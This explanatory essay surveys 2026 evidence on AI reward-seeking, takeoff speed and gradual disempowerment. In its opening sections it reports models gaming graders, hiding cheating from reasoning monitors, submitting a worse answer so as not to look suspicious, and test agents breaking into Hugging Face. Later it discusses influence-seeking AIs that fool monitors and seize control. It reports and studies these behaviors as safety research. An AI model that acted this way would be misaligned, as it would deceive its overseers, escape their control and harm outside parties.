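Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI, have found a way to measure part of this problem. In many training tasks, an automatic grader scores the model's work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and an aligned one behave identically whenever the grader rewards what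 the developers want.

The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on invented documents to give them opposite beliefs. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. Both copies then got a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. If a model cares about what the grader rewards, its two copies should behave differently. The researchers used documents instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt because the model might have disbelieved the prompt or realized that it was being tested.

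They applied this method to versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved during *reinforcement learning*, a kind of training that rewards models for successful behavior. None had gone through safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
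| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts. The difference is more informative than the individual rates, because reading so much about honesty probably made both copies more honest. The researchers also tested preferences about coding style in 14 other evaluations. On average, later versions sided with the grader against users or developers more often, though the strength of this trend varied.

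A separate experiment used gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model. When the model had learned to cheat on tests during training, its average shift toward the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

These results support Christiano's claim that people can study such failures before a critical try. The researchers found a bad tendency in a fairly weak model and measured how it grew. They did not show that anyone can remove it, and Højmark and colleagues explain why the usual methods may fail. A reward-seeking model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward gets a high score, so training has nothing to penalize. Safety training might only teach it what graders reward in certain settings. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognized a conflict between a user and a grader as a test and wrote the code the user preferred.

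Developers might respond by training models on a wider range of tasks, but Højmark and colleagues doubt this would be enough, because a competent reward-seeker could score well on the new tasks too. Finding what causes reward-seeking may be more useful. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

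### Corrections that hide failures

Google found a clear case of a correction that hid the behavior it was meant to stop. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. In one training run, Google accidentally exposed this written reasoning to a penalty for taking shortcuts. Words related to cheating became 61 percent less frequent during the run, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). But signs of cheating in the model's solutions became 26 percent more frequent, and the share of cheating that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

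If cheating itself also rose by 26 percent, every 100 cases at the start, 11 of them silent, would have become 126 at the end, about 46 of them silent. Silent cheating would have roughly quadrupled, while openly mentioned cheating would have fallen only from about 89 cases to 80. A developer who looked only at the vocabulary would have thought the penalty was working very well.

Google also had a comparable run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning its cheating at about the same rate throughout training, so the penalty is probably why the model stopped mentioning it in the affected run. The affected run was small, and no released model came from it.

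So the correction hid a failure, but Google noticed and measured the effect in a small run. The lesson that penalizing written reasoning can hide cheating could easily carry over to stronger models. The case also fits Bensinger's worry about patches, since Google could detect the hidden cheating only because the solutions contained signs of it. The same comparison won't work on a future model that leaves no such signs.

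Even without such an accident, models can also try to hide what they have done. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, in which the model got unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task. It then handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Bad behavior can also carry over from minor tasks to serious ones. In *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained models to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm. The models then cheated successfully on 78 percent of tasks where cheating would do serious harm, up from 28 percent. In another experiment, after models trained on tasks without oversight, their rate of successful cheating on tasks that required evading oversight rose from 23 to 50 percent. The effect was larger in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini.

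All the tasks were artificial and similar in structure, which probably helped the habit spread. But the results suggest that developers can learn about a model's behavior when more is at stake by looking at how it behaves when little is at stake, without waiting for a disaster. The experiments don't establish whether good behavior trained on minor tasks would spread as readily.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

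In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a large number of AI agents, which are AIs that carry out tasks on their own. Some of them broke into Hugging Face, a real company whose platform people use to share AI models. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the break-in. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

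That motive resembles the reward-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured, but the resemblance doesn't prove that the same kind of training caused it. The motive also makes the incident a different kind of warning from Yudkowsky's account of an AI that waits until it can win. The agents caused harm outside their test without needing a plan to take over the world, and without waiting until they were strong enough to avoid being caught.

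The incident is evidence that people can discover failures while they are still survivable. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", and outside investigators reconstructed much of what the agents had done and why. But people discovered this one only after the safeguards had failed and another company had been harmed. Finding out what happened also doesn't correct the cause. OpenAI could make another break-in much less likely by isolating its agents better, but leave them just as willing to attempt one.

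Shlegeris expected researchers to become much more used to AIs taking unintended actions with bad consequences before superintelligence arrived, and this has started to happen. The break-in therefore counts against the premise that superintelligence will arrive in a world just like the one in 2025, but it doesn't show whether the extra experience will be enough.

Models have since shown some signs of improvement. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reported in December that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

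This suggests that developers can reduce visible cheating. OpenAI and Anthropic may have made their models less inclined to cheat, or the models may have become better at recognizing when a grader would object. Højmark and colleagues' method could help distinguish between these explanations. A model that behaves well only because it expects graders to punish cheating should start cheating again once it believes that graders reward it.

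## Is a sudden takeoff likely on present evidence?

Present evidence makes a short takeoff plausible but gives little reason to expect a large discontinuity. It is less clear whether AI will speed up its own improvement enough to cause an intelligence explosion. Some measures of AI progress rose unusually fast in 2026, but people outside the AI companies can't tell how much of the rise came from AI's own contribution and how much from computing power, data and human research.

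### How often does technology jump?

The best background evidence on discontinuities comes from history. In *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020), AI Impacts looked for inventions that might have caused a jump, chose a metric for each and collected its past values. The researchers then calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate each jump was worth. Suppose a quantity had been rising by 2 a year, stood at 600 five years ago, and now reaches 800 because of a new invention. It has made 100 years of progress in 5 years, so the jump is worth 95 years.

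The researchers examined 38 trends. They called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years of progress, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new value plainly broke from it. Twenty trends contained a jump worth at least ten years, and twelve contained one that was both large and robust. Ten events caused all the large, robust jumps.

These rates are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Two of the trends came from AI, and neither contained a jump of even ten years' progress. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in an image recognition competition that AlexNet, the neural network that started the deep learning boom, entered in 2012, but there were only two earlier years of results to compare with AlexNet's.

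*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events. Conventional explosives took about a thousand years to go from half to twice the power of TNT by weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight. They used newly discovered physics, cost an enormous amount and relied on a chain reaction that needs a minimum mass. The steamship *Great Eastern*, which lost money for years, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its engineer believed that building such a large ship was a good idea.

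The first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, is more relevant to AI. It was about four times as fast as the fastest ocean liner. But the Wright brothers' first plane had already flown about as fast as liners did, and planes had been improving gradually ever since. They couldn't take the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. Similarly, if AIs gradually got better at research but made too many errors to finish a project alone, the number they finished alone could jump once they became reliable enough.

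Grace thinks people could have predicted one jump of this kind, when the first intercontinental missile broke the speed record by a wide margin. Missile speeds were rising faster than plane speeds, and a missile has to go extremely fast to cross an ocean without power for most of the way. A jump in one measure therefore doesn't have to surprise people who are watching other measures.

Some inventions mainly changed the rate of progress. The highest temperature at which any known material could superconduct rose by 0.41 degrees a year before researchers discovered a new ceramic superconductor in 1987, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards.

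History is a weaker guide if AI differs from other technologies, and AI Impacts also examined reasons to think it does. One is that intelligence may depend on a single simple insight, so progress would jump when somebody found it. AI Impacts replied that people have made many simple inventions and large jumps are still rare. Another is that a company with one advanced AI can immediately run a huge number of copies. But this is true of all software, and the copies usually replace a program that is only slightly worse.

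An experiment on recent progress also counts against the idea of a single insight. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small language models using the published methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The data improved because people collected more text and filtered it better, and the designs improved through many small changes. The experiment can't rule out an insight that nobody has found yet or that a company has kept secret.

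### When does AI improving AI accelerate?

AI progress could become very fast without any jump, as Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows with a toy model. Suppose one AI can do every part of AI research and writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs.

Whether progress then accelerates depends on how many papers the next doubling takes. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the second takes six papers, which two AIs need three months to write. The third takes 18 papers, which four AIs need four and a half months to write, so progress slows down. If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1. Added up forever, these times come to eight months, at which point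 the model predicts infinite progress. (Some physical limit would intervene before then.)

The standard equation generalizes this. Let *A* be the level of AI software, meaning how much useful thinking a fixed set of chips can produce. If AIs do all the research, the amount of research effort is proportional to *A*. Two further numbers determine what this effort achieves:

- ***λ* (lambda)** is the return to research effort. If *λ* is 1, twice the effort brings progress twice as fast. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work.
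- ***β* (beta)** is the rate at which ideas get harder to find as software improves.

The percentage growth rate of *A* is then proportional to

*A*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*) = *A*^(*λ* − *β*).

Progress accelerates if *r* = *λ*/*β* is greater than 1. Forethought describes *r* as the number of times software doubles when total research to date doubles.

In this model, each doubling of *A* takes 2^(*β* − *λ*) times as long as the one before. If *λ* is 1 and *β* is 0.8, that factor is about 0.87. If the first doubling takes 12 months, five doublings take

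12 × (1 + 0.87 + 0.76 + 0.66 + 0.57) ≈ 46 months.

The table compares this with other cases. Five doublings make *A* 32 times as large.

| *λ* | *β* | *r* | Length of each doubling, in months | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.8 | 12, 14.3, 17.0, 20.2, 24 | 87 months |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12, 12 | 60 months |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9, 6.9 | 46 months |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2, 3 | 34 months |
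| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 12, 10.1, 8.5, 7.1, 6 | 44 months |

Progress may not feel explosive at first even when *r* is above 1, which is often treated as the condition for an explosion. When *r* is 1.25, the fifth doubling comes only 14 months earlier than it would under steady growth. The last two rows have the same *r* but differ by about ten months, because *r* determines whether progress accelerates, while the difference between *λ* and *β* determines how quickly.

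The length of the first doubling can matter more than *r*. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the efficiency of AI software was doubling about every six months, and that full automation might cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling took one month, all the times in the table would shrink to a twelfth. Even with an *r* of 0.8, five doublings would take about seven months. So takeoff could be short even if the feedback loop is too weak to cause an intelligence explosion.

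### How large is *r*?

Researchers can estimate *r* by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research behind it has grown. Forethought collects several estimates, mostly from the research group Epoch AI. For computer vision, the central estimate is 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. The other central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of finding the best plan under constraints), and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard form of logic puzzle.

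Forethought raises these estimates to between 1 and 4 for modern AI, because they leave out some kinds of progress, including new abilities and improvements made after a model's main training. It then lowers them to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers got more computing power for experiments every year, and researchers with a fixed set of chips might find fewer good ideas.

That range is too wide to support a prediction. If *λ* is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the first five doublings take less than three years when *r* is 2 and 31 years when *r* is 0.5.

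AIs might get around a shortage of chips by running small experiments and extrapolating from them. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. Training time could also slow progress, since the largest models often take months to train. But if training became 30 times as efficient, a company could train a model in a third of the time and still get the equivalent of ten times the computing power. Forethought concludes that an intelligence explosion from software alone is reasonably likely, but that nobody can be confident either way.

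MacAskill's best guess is that full automation would bring three to five years of progress in one year. This is milder than many forecasts, but most people would still call it a short takeoff. He gives much larger explosions a probability of perhaps 10 to 20 percent.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also argues that progress could be rapid even if *r* doesn't exceed 1. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in 2025 that the number of AIs companies could run at a given level of ability was growing about 25-fold a year, roughly tenfold from efficiency and the rest from additional chips. They estimated that human research effort was growing by about 4 percent a year. If AIs ever match the total research effort of humans while those trends continue, total effort will start growing far faster than it ever has.

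In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) doubts that such rapid growth would last. He argues that long periods of accelerating growth are so unusual that predicting one requires very strong evidence. A famous 1960 model fitted to world population growth implied that the population would become infinite in 2026, but growth slowed instead. Grace found that the size of British warships followed a similar curve, which headed for infinity in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* was built shortly before then, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

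Thorstad's second reason is that good ideas get harder to find. The productivity of semiconductor research did fall 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, as he points out, but this doesn't imply a low *r*. Over that period, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, or about 21 times in all. Sustaining this took about an 18-fold increase in research effort, which is only about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced roughly five doublings of transistors, so *r* was roughly 5. Forethought gives a similar estimate for AI chips. Chip progress didn't explode, because better chips couldn't do the work of the people who designed them.

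His objection about bottlenecks is stronger. If nine-tenths of the steps in a process become instantaneous but the rest can't be sped up, the whole process becomes only ten times as fast. In AI research, the slow steps might be large experiments or building new chip factories. These bottlenecks could well prevent an intelligence explosion, but research that goes ten times as fast would still fit a decade of work into a year.

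Thorstad also expects physical limits to slow growth, and he doubts that intelligence rises in proportion to computing power. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. Making *A* 32 times as large might therefore improve an AI's abilities by five equal steps rather than 32-fold. Those steps would still come faster and faster if *r* were above 1.

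These objections are strongest against the hypothesis Thorstad criticizes, in which AI progress keeps accelerating until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. They are weaker against a shorter burst of progress, because an AI might be able to take over well before it reached the limits he describes.

### What did companies measure in 2026?

The most direct evidence on speed comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. In Epoch AI's table, the highest score rose from about 145 at the end of March 2025 to about 159 in early March 2026. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the trend at about 14 points a year since September 2024.

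On November 9, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record. *The Epoch Brief* of November 11 noted that this beat the earlier trend. But five points is about four months of progress at the old rate, and a jump equal to ten years of progress, by AI Impacts' method, would take about 140 points. Anthropic's lead was also brief, since OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record within about a week.

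*Pretraining loss* changed more dramatically. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this measure on November 22. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the intelligence of modern AI comes mainly from learning to predict, and that companies should use this measure in shared safety standards.

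Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls by about 0.117 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. OpenAI is therefore about four and a half years ahead of its old trend. This is a large change in the rate of progress, like the one in superconductors, but it isn't a single jump.

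The old rate may also make the change look bigger than it is. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. That drop, between late 2022 and March 2023, is larger than three years of decline at the old rate. Loss must then have fallen very slowly until 2026. It was about 0.76 for a model that started producing groundbreaking mathematics, so it fell by an average of roughly 0.06 a year over the whole period. The new rate is two to three times that average.

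gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that fits this pattern. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once, along with computing power that it had not yet used for pretraining. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely right, but thinks other explanations should have to beat it. If it is right, loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has caught up. If AI is driving the change, the fast rate should last longer.

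Pachocki expects more to come. He wrote in his post that a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably happen as soon as 2027.

Loss also leaves out much of what makes an AI capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published a similar record of that company's loss. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it isn't affected by reinforcement learning.

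The reverse can happen too, since loss broke from its trend in 2026 but the Epoch index apparently didn't. METR researchers proposed an explanation on December 5, which the Swedish news site Techkoll summarized in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They suggested that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers, which affects tests of capability but not loss. METR presents this as a hypothesis that has had less review than its usual reports. If it is right, the Epoch index isn't simply missing a general acceleration. Still, one record above the trend in November is too little to show that the trend has changed.

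### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Companies disagree about this, and sometimes a single company gives different impressions. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI was writing most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

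In an interview in late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called AI's contribution to building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true if AI's help has only offset the increasing difficulty of the remaining problems. But the October report is better evidence about acceleration because it compares progress with an earlier trend.

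Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. It also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about how to put it together.

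METR published a graph of the capabilities of Anthropic's models, and readers drew different conclusions from it. METR had argued against there being only a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted the data in several ways and found that a jump also fits well if progress afterwards is 1.63 times as fast as before. This would be consistent with a larger model followed by some help from AI, but there are too few data points to establish the cause.

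In a late-2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger suggests an explanation that needs no feedback loop. OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it began using large-scale reinforcement learning to train models to reason. Anthropic's progress also roughly doubled in speed, but not until late 2025. If AI coding assistants caused Anthropic's speedup, it is odd that OpenAI's progress sped up similarly when such assistants were still poor. Anthropic may simply have benefited from the same training method later.

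The table shows what each finding contributes. A blank means that the finding is not much evidence either way.

| Evidence from 2026 | Short takeoff | Discontinuity | AI improving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index | Fast, steady progress, with a recent record above the trend | Against a large jump so far | |
| OpenAI's loss, as Cotra and colleagues analyze it | For, if the new rate lasts | A change of rate rather than a jump | Possible cause, but gw's explanation also fits |
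| Google DeepMind's October report | | Against a jump at that company | No significant speed-up so far |
| Kavukcuoglu's November remarks | | | A major contribution, but without a measurement |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | | A jump is one possible reading | Unresolved |

These findings are stronger evidence about the present than about a future in which AIs do all the research. As long as people do part of the work, they can slow down the rest, so a weak effect today doesn't rule out a strong one after full automation. Fast progress today also doesn't show that *r* will stay above 1 at that point.

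None of these findings determines how hard alignment is, because they measure what AIs can do or how quickly that changes, not what the AIs aim at. For example, Højmark and colleagues found that o3 became much more reward-seeking during reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss can't reflect that change, because it happened after pretraining.

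## Can AI bring disaster with no sudden event at all?

AI could bring disaster with no sudden event if people lost influence over the world a little at a time and could never get it back. In some accounts, the cause is misaligned AI, so they are gradual versions of the difficulty reading. In others, each AI does what its user wants, and people lose control anyway because competition favors whoever relies least on human workers and human judgment.

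People could become permanently disempowered while remaining numerous and rich. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing meaningful influence over where civilization is going, with no realistic way of restoring it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes three forms of disempowerment that Bales distinguished in 2024. AIs might actively exercise power over people (domination), undermine people's power to get what they want (incapacitation), or play the key role in deciding humanity's future (disenfranchisement). Disenfranchisement doesn't require any AI to oppose anyone.

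The condition about restoring influence is the harder one for a gradual story to meet, because a slow decline gives people years or decades to respond, while a successful surprise attack leaves nobody able to. Each gradual story therefore needs a reason why people wouldn't use that time to change course.

### Measurable goals and influence-seeking AIs

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two problems. The first is that trial and error works best for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can test many messages and keep the ones that work. It can't use this method to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for her, because no quick measurement shows whether it has succeeded. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so Christiano expects AI to widen the gap in how well people achieve the two kinds of goal.

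Suppose a city has 1,000 crimes a year, residents report 60 percent of them, and officials tell an AI to reduce the number of reports. If it prevents 100 crimes, reports fall from 600 to 540. If it makes reporting so tedious that residents report only 40 percent, reports fall to 400 even though it hasn't prevented any crimes. An AI that tries both will choose the second.

For a while, people can notice such problems and choose better measures. But as society becomes more complex, this job gets too hard for unaided people, so they give it to AIs as well, which they have to train on yet another measure. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. People really are getting richer, so even well-informed observers disagree about whether anything is wrong. Christiano thinks there may never be a time when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

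The second problem is that training may produce AIs that seek influence for themselves. Training searches through a huge number of ways of thinking and keeps those that score well. An influence-seeking AI would score well, because doing its job is a good way to gain influence. If developers then give more responsibility to AIs that seem nice, an influence-seeking AI's best strategy is to seem nice. Other AIs could monitor for this behavior, but only while they can outthink the AIs they are monitoring. Training might also make the monitors seek influence.

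In Christiano's account, the problem of influence-seeking AIs usually ends suddenly. People eventually depend on AI so heavily that they couldn't recover if many systems failed together, which gives these AIs less reason to behave well. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack then sets off a chain of failures. Christiano also describes a quieter ending, in which military leaders give an order one day and nothing happens.

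He wasn't sure how often training would produce influence-seeking AIs. He thought AIs might already be doing roughly the right thing before they were sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve their scores. But, in line with the difficulty reading, he didn't think the problem depended on speed. He thought fast progress would make it worse, and in a fast enough takeoff he expected essentially the same problems to occur inside one AI lab instead of across the world.

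### Slow damage and a sudden collapse

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes *decisive* from *accumulative* risk. Decisive risk involves an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, that destroys humanity or its prospects. In accumulative risk, many smaller disruptions caused by AI weaken society until some event triggers an irreversible collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible, and the richest 0.1 percent of people control more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, distrust makes it harder to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

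In this scenario, only the build-up is gradual. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. That explains how a collapse could spread everywhere, but not why it would be permanent. It is also debatable whether this would count as AI doom, since no AI has to take control and people fight the wars.

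### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but more because economies, states and cultures can't function without them. Pay for work has made up about 60 percent of the US economy for over a century. Companies make what people want because people have money, and people have money mainly because companies need their work. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. Even a harmful ideology needs enough living believers to survive.

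AI could end this dependence. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to do the rest. A calculator does arithmetic, but somebody still has to know which calculation to do. An AI that could do both would leave much less for people to do. The closest existing comparison is states that live on oil revenue instead of taxes on their citizens, and so have less need to listen to them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might be similar, and it could also have automated police.

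Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why people might not reverse this. First, companies and countries that insist on close human oversight may lose to those that don't. Second, a remedy in one area can create a problem in another. For instance, if the state taxes AI profits and gives everyone an income, people come to depend on a state that needs them less.

People might not feel any poorer as their share of income shrinks. Suppose they start with 60 percent of all income and AI-run businesses start with the other 40 percent. If people's income grows by 3 percent a year and the businesses' income grows by 30 percent, after twenty years people's income is about 81 percent higher but makes up only 1.4 percent of the total. Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of decline relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute when people can't meet their basic needs, perhaps because AIs outbid them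 for land and energy.

None of this requires an AI to seek power or disobey anyone. But if every AI obeys its owner, the owners are still in charge. A tiny group of people could end up ruling everyone else, which would be terrible, but AI would not have taken control from humanity. For AI to take control, the owners would also have to hand over their decisions and be unable to take them back. Competition might force them to do that if there were many rivals, but it is less likely to force a few companies or governments that could agree on limits.

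The process could begin before AIs replace anyone. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), people will probably compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against AIs working alone. If those teams win because they are more efficient, even though the assistants lead them to produce work that fits human values less well, important work will start to drift away from what people value.

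Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group both describe societies sliding toward catastrophe with little opposition, through feedback loops that only make things worse. But people do organize against technology that threatens them. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters demanded protection from AI in 2023. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize than the textile workers were. Countries also differ in their laws and institutions, so AI is unlikely to affect them all in the same way. Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of superintelligence could cause an upheaval big enough to redirect or stop AI development.

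This objection is a good reason to doubt that the gradual stories would unfold smoothly, but a weaker reason to doubt their outcome. Jedlička acknowledges that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived effect. Kulveit and colleagues worry that governments with advanced AI could predict and prevent resistance. Much therefore depends on when people resist, because a strike is powerful while employers still need workers, and a revolt is more likely to succeed while the police are human. A slow takeoff would give people more time to act while they still had that power.

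### Arnold's smooth takeoff

Raymond Arnold grants the optimists a great deal in *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* (2025). He still guesses that most biological humans would die, or die out, within about 10 to 80 years of a smooth takeoff, though some might become digital minds or otherwise give up their humanity. He considers 80 years very unrealistic, and he doesn't believe the optimistic assumptions himself. They are:

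- Nobody can get political agreement on a worldwide halt or a globally controlled takeoff.
- Superintelligence is moderately likely to be somewhat nice.
- Experiments on AIs near human level show reasonably well how somewhat stronger AIs will behave.
- People keep some superhuman AIs under control and use them to build defenses that stop any AI from attempting a FOOM.
- Nobody fully solves alignment before groups of powerful, partly aligned AIs dominate the solar system.

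Disaster could come gradually through competition among digital minds, which can copy and modify themselves. Some will be "grabby", trying to spread and gather resources as fast as possible. Their descendants will tend to be grabby too, and the grabbiest will end up with the most resources. At first there is enough for everyone, and the AIs may agree to leave Earth alone. But once they have used up the solar system's free resources, they will be tempted to take Earth's, and no single authority can protect it. To avoid disaster, the first AIs have to be nice, and their successors have to stay nice through what may be the equivalent of thousands of years of change at human speed.

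Suppose one grabby group starts with a millionth of everyone else's combined resources and doubles its holdings every year, while everyone else takes two years to double theirs. After 30 years the group still has only about 3 percent as much as the others, but it catches up with them in year 40. If the others can limit its growth to their own rate, it never catches up, so the argument depends on their failing to do that.

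Arnold compares the temptation to his experience with *Factorio*, a video game about building factories on an alien planet. He tried not to harm the native creatures, but the only oil he could find at first was in the middle of one of their colonies. He eventually found oil elsewhere, but doing so took considerable time.

Robin Hanson, whose ideas Arnold draws on, doesn't seem to find this future horrifying. Arnold recalls Hanson asking people who do whether they oppose all change. Preventing such a future would take something powerful enough to police every mind in the universe, and many ways of building it would cause stagnation. Arnold agrees and says this is why the problem is hard. He and Hanson appear to disagree more about whether the outcome would be bad than about whether it would happen.

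One reader objected that someone who saw an early steam engine in 1712 could not have planned a safe route through everything that followed, and that any attempt to control the distant future might create a permanent dictatorship. The reader favored muddling through but was not confident it would work. Arnold accepted much of the comparison but thought people could still rule out some plans in advance. Another reader noted that if defenders could hold a region of space indefinitely, humanity might lose the rest of the universe without dying out.

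AIs might also foresee the competition and agree to prevent it. Arnold thinks they probably could, and he would count this as a solution. But AIs that care about what people value would have to do it while they were still dominant, and even a year's delay might be too long. He has no strong argument that they would act too late, and he admits he is very uncertain about the whole subject. His essay gives more reason to want lasting safeguards early than to predict that nobody will build them.

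### Which routes need misaligned AI?

These routes to disaster have different causes, and some of them include a sudden event after all.

| Route | Does it need misaligned AI? | Does it end suddenly? | Which reading does it support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want | Yes | No | Difficulty |
| Influence-seeking AIs spread | Yes | Usually | Difficulty |
| Disruptions build up until something triggers a collapse | No | Yes | Neither |
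| Institutions stop needing people | No | No | Neither |
| Partly aligned AIs compete for resources | Partly | Not necessarily | Difficulty, in part |

Two of the routes support neither reading because the failure comes from competition and institutions. Even if we could reliably give AIs the aims we chose, companies could still replace their workers and governments could still lose interest in their citizens. A defender of Yudkowsky and Soares therefore can't use gradual disempowerment as evidence that alignment is hard, and refuting both readings wouldn't show that AI is safe.

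The distinction depends partly on whose wishes count. Suppose a company tells an AI to maximize profit, and the AI does so by manipulating customers. The customers are equally badly off whatever the company wanted, but if it only wanted money, the AI is aligned with its user and the failure lies in the company's incentives. If the company instead used profit as a rough measure of how well it was serving people, the AI has pursued a stand-in for the company's real goal, as Christiano feared.

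Arnold's route to disaster combines AIs that are only partly aligned with competition that makes them worse. But competition could have a similar effect even if the AIs were obedient. One of his readers pointed out that if people can order their own superintelligences to build weapons in secret, the most vicious people may strike first and win. Preventing that would take both reliable AI and an enforceable agreement among the people in charge.

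### The case that AI is a normal technology

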